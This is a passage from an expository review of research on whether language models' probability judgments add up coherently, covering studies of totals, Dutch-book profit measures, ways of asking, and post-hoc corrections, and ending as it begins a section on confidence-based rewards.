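The idea that models and people share this kind of error is older than Jev. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events. One question was how probable it is that a randomly selected day in England in 2025 will be rainy, and others asked about "cold", "rainy and cold", "rainy or cold" and so on. They then combined the answers into sums that must equal zero, such as

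*P*(A) + *P*(B and not A) − *P*(A or B) = 0

The probability of "A or B" should equal the probability of A plus the probability of B without A, because these two exclusive parts make up "A or B". Adding the parts and subtracting the whole should therefore give zero. When people judge the probabilities, such sums average close to zero if they add as many probabilities as they subtract, and drift away from zero if they add more. All four models showed the same pattern. The larger models' sums drifted less, but no model's judgments were coherent.

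Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. In this theory, a person brings to mind *N* cases, counts how many contain the event, and combines the count with a prior guess. The guess works like 2β extra cases, half of which contain the event. If the event's share among all the cases the person could think of is θ, the average judgment is

(*N*θ + β) / (*N* + 2β)

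Adding this up over *n* exhaustive outcomes, whose values of θ sum to one, gives a total of

1 + (*n* − 2)β / (*N* + 2β)

Zhu and Griffiths didn't calculate this total, but it follows from their equation. With *N* = 10 cases and β = 1, two outcomes total 1, three total 1.08 and ten total 1.67. The equation for the total has the same form as the noise formula, with β/(*N* + 2β) as the error rate, so average totals can't show which of the two theories is right.

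They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because predicting the next word can be viewed as Bayesian inference. This argument assumes that the order of the words in a prompt doesn't matter, which they concede may not be strictly true. A bigger problem is that neither theory allows three outcomes to total less than one on average, so neither can explain the later result of 0.71 from Qwen's token probabilities. Their own experiment couldn't have found such a total because they never asked for the probability that neither event happens, which is needed to make the outcomes exhaustive.

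### Pairs in older models

Both theories also imply that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should total one on average, but many models fail even this test. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) tested seven models current in 2024 on claims nobody can settle for certain, such as whether left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. They asked about each claim and its negation five times and averaged the answers.

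GPT-4o's totals were more than 5 points away from 100 percent on 82 percent of the claims, more than 10 points away on 59 percent and more than 15 points away on 46 percent. Totals from the small model Llama 3 8B were more than 15 points away on 90 percent of the claims. Asking the models to think step by step made almost no difference on average. Freedman and Toni don't report whether the totals were too high or too low. Averaging five answers should have removed much of the random noise, so noise is unlikely to explain errors this common.

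Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested models that had been trained to continue text but not yet to answer questions. They converted token probabilities into the probability that a word is an acceptable continuation. "Dog", for example, should be acceptable after "a golden retriever is a" but not after "a golden retriever is not a". A pair like this passes the test when one probability is above one half and the other is below. Twelve models with up to 14 billion parameters passed on only 16 to 23 percent of such pairs, and the larger ones did little or no better. On pairs of incompatible categories, such as "mammal" and "reptile", they passed on 49 to 68 percent.

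These results don't include totals and are only distantly related to an assistant's hedging. But they suggest that learning to predict text isn't enough to make a model treat a statement and its negation as mutually exclusive. If an assistant treats them that way, it probably learned to in later training or works it out while answering.

### GPT-5 and the election questions

GPT-5's totals for pairs of outcomes were almost exactly right. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) took 78 questions from an experiment run shortly before the 2020 presidential election, in which Americans estimated how likely Biden and Trump were to win particular states. They ran GPT-5 once for each of 553 participants, telling it to answer as a person of the same age, gender, education and home state.

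For each state, Biden's chance and Trump's chance should add up to 1. GPT-5's totals were off by 0.00004 on average, and people's were off by 0.248. In Georgia, GPT-5 rated Trump about 10 points above Biden on average, or roughly 55% to 45%, so it didn't get accurate totals just by always answering 0% or 100%.

But Imannezhad and colleagues let GPT-5 see its seven most recent answers, a limit they chose to imitate human memory. The six questions about single states came first, so whenever GPT-5 judged Biden's chance in Ohio after Trump's, it could still see the earlier number and only had to subtract. Li and colleagues didn't give their models this opportunity. The near-perfect score therefore shows that GPT-5 knows the rule and applies it, but is weaker evidence about whether separate judgments would agree.

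Tests on pairs of outcomes leave a lot unchecked, even when the model answers honestly and separately for each outcome. A model that pulls every probability towards one half at Jev's rate, with *d* = 0.14, would turn true chances of 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.644 and 0.356, which still total one. For three causes with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same model would answer 0.5, 0.356 and 0.284, which total 1.14. It would fail every test on three outcomes despite passing every test on pairs.

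The election study also tests sets of four outcomes, the possible combinations of winners in two states, whose probabilities must total one. GPT-5's totals missed by 0.001 on average, which leaves practically no room for a pull towards one half, since that pull would make the four probabilities total 1 + 2*d*. People's totals missed by 1.25 on average. Since a total can't be below zero, many of the human totals must have been above two.

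This is the best result any of these studies found for judgments of more than two outcomes, but elections are an easy case. If *a* and *b* are Biden's chances in two states, a model can multiply its way to all four combinations, and

*ab* + *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 1

whatever *a* and *b* are. Three car parts or six diagnoses don't form a grid like this, so a model can't get their probabilities to add up by multiplying two numbers. It has to weigh each cause against all the others.

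GPT-5 also made errors that don't show up in a total. In 18.8 percent of its judgments about two states together, it gave the combination a higher probability than one of the two results alone, compared with 58.5 percent for people. An example would be giving Biden a 30 percent chance of winning Ohio but a 35 percent chance of winning both Ohio and Michigan. The four combinations can still total 100 percent if they imply a different chance of winning Ohio from the one GPT-5 stated earlier. Similarly, an assistant using hedging words could describe a list of causes coherently, then contradict the list when a user asks about one cause alone.

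Knowledge of the real results doesn't seem to explain GPT-5's performance. When Imannezhad and colleagues repeated the test with 100 of the profiles and an imaginary 2028 election between unnamed candidates, complementarity was no worse, and the rate of impossible combinations fell to 12.9 percent.

GPT-5 did much better than Qwen3.8-27B, possibly because it is a stronger model, as Li and colleagues suggest when they warn against generalizing from Qwen. GPT-5 also reasoned before answering, while Qwen had its reasoning switched off, and GPT-5 had some of its earlier answers in context. Running GPT-5 on the three-label questions, with a fresh request for each, would partly separate these explanations, but nobody appears to have published that test.

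### Rival answers to open questions

In all these tests, the researchers supplied the outcomes. The totals get much larger when a model comes up with the outcomes itself. Matta and colleagues had Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking answer 1,500 short factual questions 16 times each. After each answer, they asked the model for the probability that it was correct. They then grouped answers with the same meaning and added up the groups' probabilities.

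The totals differed from 1 by an average of 5.06 with verbalized probabilities and 4.13 with token probabilities. A total can be at most 1 too low, so errors this large must come almost entirely from totals that are too high. The typical verbalized total was therefore around 6, which requires at least six rival answers, all rated close to certain. The correct answer may not have been among them, in which case the total should have been 0.

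Other models varied widely in a smaller run with 200 questions. With verbalized probabilities, Qwen3-14B's totals missed 1 by 7.5, Gemma 3 27B's by 5.0 and Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.87. Llama 3.2 3B's totals missed by exactly 1.000, with no variation. It most likely gave every answer a probability of zero, which would make its totals too low rather than too high.

In this experiment, each probability came right after the model gave an answer. Kim and Kang's experiment showed how strongly the preceding text can change a token probability, so this setup may have inflated the numbers. But totals above one also occur without this setup. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) had the small model Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, then asked it about each candidate separately. They used the token probability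 of "yes" and gave less weight to candidates that repeated each other. Many totals still exceeded one, and they tended to be higher for questions the model answered wrongly.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin blame suggestibility, meaning that when a model knows little about a topic, a question can make a claim seem more credible just by mentioning it. In their example, a model that has never heard of a person might give a 60 percent chance to a birth year of 1980 and also to a birth year of 1990. They point out that this isn't strictly irrational, because each question gives the model different information by mentioning a different claim.

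That defence works for open questions, where mentioning a year could be a hint, but not for Jev, because every question in that test listed all three labels, so mentioning one gave the model no new information. A user who adds up the separate answers still gets 120 percent for two birth years.

Suggestibility and a pull towards one half both push totals above one, but they would affect the hedging words differently. Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that suggestibility multiplies all the probabilities in a set by roughly the same factor. A cause with a 1 percent chance then stays below 2 percent even if the total reaches 1.5, and the model would still call it very unlikely. With a pull towards one half, a far-fetched cause gains more than any other. Adding absurd causes to a list would therefore distinguish the two effects, since the total would grow with every addition under a pull towards one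 half but barely change under suggestibility.

### Which human patterns reappear

The table compares three predictions of support theory with the models' answers.

| Human pattern | Jev | Qwen, token | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes total about one | nearly: 1.05 | no: 0.74 | yes |
| Three or more outcomes total more than one | yes: 1.14 | reversed: 0.71 | no: four outcomes total one |
| Spelling out a possibility raises its probability | reversed: −0.050 | reversed: −0.063 | not tested |

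Jev comes closest to people. Its total of 1.14 is almost the same as the 1.15 that Windschitl's students gave for three outcomes in one version of the Senate race. But in the third row, support theory predicts that people will find "either Y or Z" more probable than "not X", and both Jev and Qwen found it less probable.

That reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Every question defined all three labels, so the meaning of "not X" was already fairly clear and spelling it out added little. The two questions also differ in wording, and Jev's answers to negated questions were higher than the pull towards one half would predict. A better test would leave the alternatives unnamed in one version, as when a mechanic asks about "some other part", and list them in the other.

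Qwen's total of 0.71 is also less of a reversal than it seems. Its token probabilities for "yes" were too low for every kind of question, including those about two labels at once. Qwen's separate answers for Y and Z added up to 0.041 more than its answer to "either Y or Z", and Jev's added up to 0.137 more. In this narrower sense, both models are subadditive, like people. Qwen's low total seems to reflect how readily it produces the word "yes" rather than how it weighs the labels. Its verbalized probabilities, which are closer to what a user would read, were not too low on average.

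Windschitl's students gave totals below one when the evidence was weak, as it was for Pat the rock climber. Qwen3-8B's totals, by contrast, tended to be higher on the questions it got wrong, where it presumably knew least, although some of those totals were close to zero. If its hedging words followed these numbers, it would call several rival answers "likely" mainly on topics it knows little about.

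## How the way of asking changes the total

In the tests on three labels, a model answered each question without seeing its other answers. But an assistant that lists every possible cause in one reply can make the later items fit the earlier ones. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured how much this matters by asking about the same events in different ways.

### The largest guaranteed profit

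Andrews and Sarkar asked models about a stock's return on the next trading day. The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and defined four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. The next return must fall in exactly one of them. Including combinations such as "below −1 or at least 1", there are 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one.

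These 14 events have to satisfy many rules besides the one about the total, so Andrews and Sarkar needed a measure that covers them all. Imagine a bettor who can bet for or against any event at the model's stated probabilities. A set of bets that makes money whatever happens is a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test, because a bettor who has one can make the profit as large as they like by raising the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar cap the stakes at one unit in total, which turns the profit into a measure of degree:

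profit = max over *b* of min over *j* of Σ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ), where Σ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses the stakes that earn the most in the worst outcome. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposed using de Finetti's theorem on language models in this way. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) had already built a measure from betting profits, but it checks only selected rules. A forecaster breaks one of these rules, for example, by giving both American parties a 60 percent chance of winning the same election.

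In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two parts total 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the whole. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each part for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a unit on the whole for 0.2722. If the return lands in either part, the bettor collects a third and pays out a third. If it lands outside both, no bet pays. Either way, the bettor keeps about 0.011.

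The profit is also the smallest margin of error that would make the answers coherent, if every stated probability could move up or down by up to that much. In the example, raising both parts by 0.011 and lowering the whole by 0.011 makes them agree. The total for *n* exhaustive outcomes can therefore differ from 1 by at most *n* times the profit.

The three numbers in the example are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model therefore seems to have counted how many of the past returns fell in each range, and to have found 49 days for the whole range but 47 for its two parts combined.

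### Fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days (one stock on one date), asking each question in a fresh session. The most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with an average profit of 0.002. Its profit exceeded 0.01 on about 6 of the 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent at 0.199, so on average at least one of its 14 answers had to move by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent. The nine closed models fell between these two: Claude Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, three versions of GPT-5.6, and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

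A profit of 0.002 means that GPT-OSS-120B's separate answers for the four ranges must have totalled within about 0.01 of one on average. That is far closer than the 1.14 from Jev or the 0.71 from Qwen's token probabilities, even though the model answered in fresh sessions and couldn't see its earlier answers. The list of past returns probably helped, because a model that counts the same 60 days each time will get shares that add up to one, apart from counting errors. The question about a car that won't start gives the model no such list to count from.

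The results for more distant events fit this explanation. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times as high. A model may be less likely to rely on a simple count for a day so far off, but these prompts were also longer and more complicated.

Accuracy varied much less than coherence. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25. Squaring explains part of the contrast, since a probability that is off by 0.2 adds only 0.04 to the expected score for that event. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but someone who looked only at Brier scores would hardly notice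 that Mistral's answers contradicted each other.

Coherence also fell when the events had more connections. In one comparison, Andrews and Sarkar asked about eight events involving two stocks. Four were single ranges for one stock, and four were combinations of ranges for both. The average profit was 0.001 higher when the four combinations together made up one of the single ranges than when they were spread over different ranges. The same comparison for two days gave a difference of 0.002. Both differences are small, but about as large as GPT-OSS-120B's entire profit in the basic test.

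### What raised and lowered incoherence

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B for all their experiments on how questions are asked. When they put all 14 events into a single question, the profit almost disappeared, leaving about as much as rounding to four decimals would cause.

The improvement depended on which events appeared together. Asking about an event and its complement in one question lowered the profit, while pairing events that neither contain nor complement each other raised it. Including a second event apparently helps only if the model can use it to check its answer about the first.

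Asking repeatedly and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95 percent of the answers were identical in all five runs. The kind of random error that Costello and Watts propose for people would have varied from run to run. A user who starts a new chat to check this model's number will usually get the same number, even if it is wrong.

Extra information had mixed effects. Profits fell when the prompt stated how many of the 60 returns lay in each range, which removed the need to count. They rose sharply when the prompt included a headline about the company, and also when it told the model to count the returns, use the shares as starting estimates and then apply its own judgment. In the last two cases, the model had something to interpret and may have done so differently for each event.

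Even remarks with no bearing on the stock raised incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person making the request. Most had a reliable effect, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and one about a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the person's "gut says the probability is around 70%". Some notes multiplied the profit about tenfold.

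Simple arithmetic shows why a repeated 70 percent is so harmful. Suppose it pulls every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7. The total for four exhaustive outcomes then rises from 1 to

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.7 = 1.18

For two outcomes the total would be only 1.04, and for ten it would be 1.6. (The size of the pull is invented for the illustration.)

The hunch is somewhat relevant, though, because in each session it refers to the range being asked about. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's defence of suggestible models therefore applies to the hunch but not to the phone battery.

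### Three options, together and apart

The stock experiments don't report totals, but *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports them for problems with three exhaustive options whose correct probabilities are known. Four models, including Qwen3-8B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, gave probabilities under three conditions: in one answer with an instruction that they sum to 100 percent, in one answer without that instruction, and in response to a separate request for each option. Jhang then rescaled every set to total 100 percent.

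| Way of asking | Average total | Average error before rescaling | Average error after rescaling | Best option correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, with the rule | 102.6% | 9.05 points | 8.67 points | 77.7% |
| One answer, without the rule | 101.1% | 7.63 points | 7.40 points | 81.6% |
| Separate requests | 100.3% | 8.44 points | 6.96 points | 80.1% |

The average total was closest to 100 with separate requests and furthest from it with the explicit rule, but averages hide errors in opposite directions. Rescaling can only improve a set of answers that doesn't already total 100, and it cut the error of the separate answers by 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 for joint answers without the rule. So individual totals from separate requests probably missed 100 by more than those from joint requests without the rule, with high and low totals cancelling out in the average.

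After rescaling, errors were reliably larger for joint answers with the rule than for joint or separate answers without it, although the difference between the two joint conditions only just passed the test. Jhang found no reliable difference in error between joint and separate answers without the rule, and none in how often the models picked the best option. Asking about the options together therefore made the numbers add up better without clearly making them more accurate.

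Newer closed models also give different probabilities when asked about related events together rather than separately. Jhang gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash character sketches, and asked how likely it was that the person fitted an unlikely description B, or fitted both B and another description, A. The probability of "both" can't exceed that of B. The estimate for "both" minus the estimate for B was, on average, 2.3 to 3.4 points lower when the two statements were in the same request than when each had its own. These averages don't show how many individual answers rated "both" as more likely than B.

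Putting questions into one request has no such effect on Jev. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) compared Jev's answers to yes/no questions about each option when they were asked in one request and in separate requests. The answers differed by 0.043, less than the 0.047 difference when the separate requests were repeated. Including as many as 128 unrelated questions in a request changed a choice between two options by less than 0.0006. Jev seems to answer each question in isolation, so its totals would stay too high. Asking the questions together can help only if a model can take its other answers into account.

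### Asking for a whole distribution

Some researchers ask for a complete set of probabilities to better estimate the model's confidence in its best answer. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) required models to list all possible answers and give them probabilities that sum to 1. For open questions, where no list can be complete, the prompt added "None of the above". The comparison methods asked for one answer with a confidence, or for two guesses with a probability each. In an example of the second method, the probabilities of the two guesses total 110 percent.

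The table gives the gap between confidence and accuracy, measured by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the differences.

| Model and task | One answer | Two guesses | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1, open questions | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B, open questions | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |

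Asking for a whole distribution made the models much less overconfident. Much of the improvement came from requiring the numbers to total 1. Without that requirement, GPT-4.1's gap on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223. Rescaling the unconstrained numbers afterwards to total 1 reduced the gap to 0.109, lower than with the requirement. This agrees with Jhang's result for three listed options.

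On open questions, GPT-4.1's gap was smaller with the instruction than with rescaling (0.100 against 0.125), but Qwen3-4B's was larger (0.331 against 0.302). Both models' confidence separated right from wrong answers better with the instruction. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, GPT-4.1 was more confident in the right one about 72 percent of the time with the instruction and 67 percent with rescaling. Wang and colleagues believe that a model assigns its confidence more carefully when it has to make the numbers fit while reasoning. The better separation supports this, but on open questions the gaps support it only for GPT-4.1.

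Including a "none of the above" option also mattered, especially for the weaker model. When Wang and colleagues removed it, Qwen3-4B's gap on open questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501. Without it, the model had to divide all the probability among the answers it had generated, even if the correct one was missing.

Asking for more numbers can also make answers worse. Qwen3-4B solved 73.4 percent of a set of olympiad problems when asked for one answer and a confidence, but only 67.0 percent when asked for a distribution. Step-by-step mathematics usually leads to a single result, so the model has no natural alternatives to list. Jhang instead had models give several estimates of the same probability. Adding a weight for each estimate raised the average error on one kind of problem from 7.75 to 10.51 points, while asking the model to work through the arithmetic lowered it to 0.76.

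### Arithmetic or judgment

A total of 1 in a joint answer may show little more than that the model made the numbers add up, which current models do easily. In Jhang's earlier *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), four models gave five estimates with weights that had to sum to 1, and the weights in every answer totalled between 0.95 and 1.05. A model can meet such a rule by giving the last item whatever weight is left.

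Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, found evidence of this kind of trade-off in a different task. Models received a few points on an unknown curve and predicted its value elsewhere, either one place at a time or everywhere in one answer. The joint predictions formed more coherent curves, because each value built on the ones before it. But they fitted both the given points and the stated type of curve less well, and an early mistake could affect every later prediction. Similarly, a model that starts by giving the battery too high a probability will have to give the other causes too little.

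When people judge all the outcomes together, their probabilities can also total one without being consistent. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports that people who assign probabilities to a list of exhaustive events tend towards giving each event an equal share, so their answers depend on how the possibilities are divided. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of related work, mostly supports this but finds that the effect depends more on context than expected.

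Suppose a mechanic believes there is a 0.5 chance that the battery is at fault, but shifts every reported probability three tenths of the way towards an equal share. If the list has three causes, the battery gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1/3, or 0.45. If the list instead separates "flat battery" from "loose battery cable" and has four entries, the two battery faults together get 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2/4, or 0.50. The probabilities on each list add up to one, but the total for battery faults is 0.05 higher on the longer list.

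When a model gives a distribution over the listed options, the total is one for every list, so detecting incoherence requires regrouping the options and comparing the probabilities. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. Its tests merge two options, split the list into groups, drop an option or borrow one from another question. As the title indicates, a model may give the merged option "A or B" less probability than it gave A alone, which is impossible if its probabilities are coherent.

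Jev's multiple-choice probabilities also always total one, but they shift when the set of options changes. Li and colleagues found that they differ from its yes/no answers even after rescaling. When researchers added options, Jev's separate yes/no answers barely changed relative to each other, but picking the option with the highest "yes" was less accurate than asking Jev to choose. So for Jev at least, the multiple-choice format gives the correct total and is more accurate, but it is also more sensitive to which options are listed.

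The near-zero profit for GPT-OSS-120B is somewhat stronger evidence of coherence than a correct total, since the probabilities of 14 overlapping events have to satisfy many rules at once. But a model can satisfy all of them by choosing four probabilities, one for each range, and adding them to get the rest. Andrews and Sarkar take the result as a sign that models can forecast more coherently when something makes them reason across events, and suggest using the profit as a reward in training. That seems reasonable, but the result doesn't show whether the four probabilities match those the model would give if asked about each range separately.

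### Words in one answer and in separate chats

Nobody appears to have compared the hedging words a model uses in a single answer with those it uses in separate conversations, so what follows is inferred from results on numerical probabilities.

A model that describes all the causes in one answer should contradict itself less often. Once it has called the battery "likely", that word is in its context when it reaches the starter motor, so it should rarely call that "likely" too. But the improvement will probably be smaller than with numbers, because the model has no exact remainder to divide among the other causes. Under ICD 203, "likely" leaves anything from 20 to 45 percent, while "70 percent" leaves exactly 30.

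When an assistant lists all the outcomes together, it can also more easily choose hedging words that fit together without consistent judgment behind them. It could write "likely", "possible" and "unlikely" because such answers usually follow that pattern, even if its separate estimates were 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31.

In separate conversations, the result should depend heavily on the model. Errors as small as GPT-OSS-120B's would change a word only if a probability lay very close to the boundary between two terms. Mistral's 20-point error is almost as wide as the ICD 203 range for "likely", so two rival causes could easily both get that word.

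What the user says should also affect the total more in separate conversations. A driver might suspect the battery in one chat and the starter motor in another, giving each about a 70 percent chance. If the model's own estimate for each is 0.45 and the driver's hunch moves it halfway to 0.70, both estimates rise to 0.575 and both causes become "likely". If the driver mentions both hunches in one chat, the model's estimates can reflect that the two can't both be right.

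Words in a single answer, however, should depend more on how the list is drawn up. Splitting the battery into two faults could turn one "likely" cause into two "unlikely" ones, which may be correct. Or it could change how probable a battery fault seems overall. A tester could check by asking about the same causes in one answer, in separate chats, and with one cause split in two, then applying the range test to all the words together.

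## Training and correcting probabilities so that they add up

If a model's probabilities don't add up, a developer can correct them before they are put into words, or train the model to give better ones. Correction works with any model, but the developer has to know how the outcomes are related. Training can help even without that information, though it can also produce probabilities that are consistent but uninformative.

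### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Suppose a model answers a separate question about each part of the car and gives 0.6 for the battery, 0.5 for the starter motor and 0.3 for the ignition switch. These add up to 1.4, and the simplest correction is to divide each number by 1.4. This kind of rescaling made separate answers more accurate in Jhang's test with three options.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, look for the coherent set of probabilities closest to the stated ones. Their method also covers overlapping events, such as "rainy" and "warm and rainy", whose probabilities can't be corrected by dividing by their total. The result depends on the distance measure used, but they prove that each measure in a wide class gives only one closest set.

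If closeness is measured by the sum of squared differences, subtracting the same amount from every probability gives the closest set that adds up to 1, as long as none falls below zero. Here, subtracting a third of the 0.4 excess from each leaves 0.467, 0.367 and 0.167. The table compares the two corrections by their Brier scores, which here are the sums of the squared errors for the three parts, so lower is better.

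| Part that has failed | As stated | Divided by the total | Closest coherent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.447 |
| Starter motor | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.647 |
| Ignition switch | 1.100 | 0.929 | 1.047 |

The closest set improves the score by 0.053 whichever part has failed. To see why, let *T* be the total and *n* the number of outcomes. Each error is the stated probability minus 1 for the outcome that happens, or minus 0 for any other. Since exactly one outcome happens, the errors always sum to *T* − 1. Subtracting *c* = (*T* − 1)/*n* from each of them lowers the sum of squares by

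2*c*(*T* − 1) − *nc*² = (*T* − 1)²/*n*

which is 0.16/3, or 0.053, for the car. The guaranteed gain shrinks quickly as the total approaches one. For Jev's average total of 1.14 it is only about 0.007.

Dividing by the total has no such guarantee. If the model had given 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, dividing by 1.4 would lower the probability of a dead battery from 0.9 to 0.64, and the score would worsen from 0.14 to 0.19 if the battery was dead. Division lowers the largest probability the most, which can worsen the score when that probability belongs to the true outcome.

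The guarantee holds beyond this example. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Predd and colleagues proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) that, under any continuous proper rule that adds up scores over events, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better in every possible outcome. No other forecast scores at least as well as a coherent forecast in every outcome. Hess and Levine's restatement of the theorem includes the size of the gain, which is at least the distance to the closest coherent set of probabilities, measured in the way that matches the scoring rule. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) explains that later proofs no longer need the score to be a sum over events but still assume that it is continuous.

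The theorem leaves the choice of scoring rule open, and different rules lead to different corrections. The logarithmic rule penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The matching correction multiplies the odds of every outcome by the same factor. For the car, that factor is about 0.55. The choice matters for the words too, as the ICD 203 terms show:

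| Correction | Battery | Starter motor | Ignition switch | ICD 203 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.300 | likely, roughly even chance, unlikely |
| Divide by the total | 0.429 | 0.357 | 0.214 | unlikely, unlikely, unlikely |
| Closest set, squared distance | 0.467 | 0.367 | 0.167 | roughly even chance, unlikely, very unlikely |
| Closest set, logarithmic rule | 0.453 | 0.356 | 0.191 | roughly even chance, unlikely, very unlikely |

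The first row fails the range test because its three terms require probabilities totaling at least 120 percent. The other rows pass. After any of the corrections, the assistant could no longer call the battery "likely". Minimizing squared distance can reduce a small probability to zero. For example, it turns 0.9, 0.45 and 0.05 into 0.725, 0.275 and 0, so the assistant would have to call the third cause impossible. The logarithmic correction never turns a positive probability into zero.

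All these corrections assume that the outcomes are exhaustive. Suppose a model gives three causes probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, leaving 0.4 for an unlisted fourth. If the fourth is the actual cause, raising the three probabilities equally so that they total one worsens the Brier score from 0.14 to 0.35.

A better Brier score also doesn't always mean more correct answers. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, moved a small model's answers to the closest coherent set without training. On pairs of a statement and its negation, accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 percent. On pairs that asked the same thing in two ways, it fell from 50.0 to 46.8 percent, because the compromise between the two answers sometimes landed on the wrong side of 50 percent.

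### Totals of one by design

Many models can't give a wrong total for a list of options, because the correction is built in. They compute a score *z* for each option and convert the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The softmax's denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities total one whatever the scores are. But this only guarantees consistency within one list. If someone merges two options into "A or B", the model computes a new score for that text, and the softmax doesn't tie it to the scores for A and B.

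In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, the study of image questions with regrouped options, Noh, Hong and Kang measured the resulting errors. They tested d3, a family of open models that, like Jev, return a probability for each option instead of text. In one example, the smallest model was asked where a guitar was in relation to a dog and gave the correct answer, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. After the researchers merged "upper left" with "bottom right", the merged option got only 0.31, and the model chose "center".

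Across 3,427 merged options, this model gave the merged option an average of 11.5 points less than the sum of its parts. In 31 percent of cases, the merged option was at least 5 points below its most probable member. Noh and colleagues call this pattern under-additivity, and it is the same as subadditivity in people. The shortfall was about as large on questions the model answered correctly (11.0 points) as on those it got wrong (12.2). It shrank to 5.4 points in the largest model (26 billion parameters).

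The models seem to score "A or B" roughly as an average of A and B. To check this, Noh and colleagues divided each option's probability by the total probability of the unmerged options. They then tested four predictions of this ratio for the merged option, "A or B". Coherence requires it to equal the sum of the ratios for A and B, but that sum was the least accurate prediction in all four models they compared. The geometric mean was the most accurate in the smallest model.

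If A has a probability of 0.6, B 0.1 and C 0.3, the ratios of A and B to C are 2 and 0.33. Adding the ratios gives "A or B" the correct probability, 0.70. Taking their geometric mean, 0.82, gives it only 0.45, which is less than the probability of A alone. In the car example, a driver who asks whether the fault is "in the battery or the ignition switch" could therefore get a weaker hedging word than one who asks only about the battery.

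Software can avoid the problem by recognizing the parts of a merged option, asking the original question and adding up the answers. When Noh and colleagues tried this on the smallest model, accuracy rose from 60.8 to 63.2 percent with no extra calls to the model. But a program that recognized only "X or Y" failed on every merged option worded differently, such as "X / Y". Common fixes for overconfidence didn't help. Making all the model's probabilities less extreme lowered the average mismatch between groupings only from 14.8 to 14.6 points.

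### Rewarding honest confidence

Training could remove the cause of these errors instead of correcting the results. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer, so training doesn't encourage the model to express doubt.

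Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

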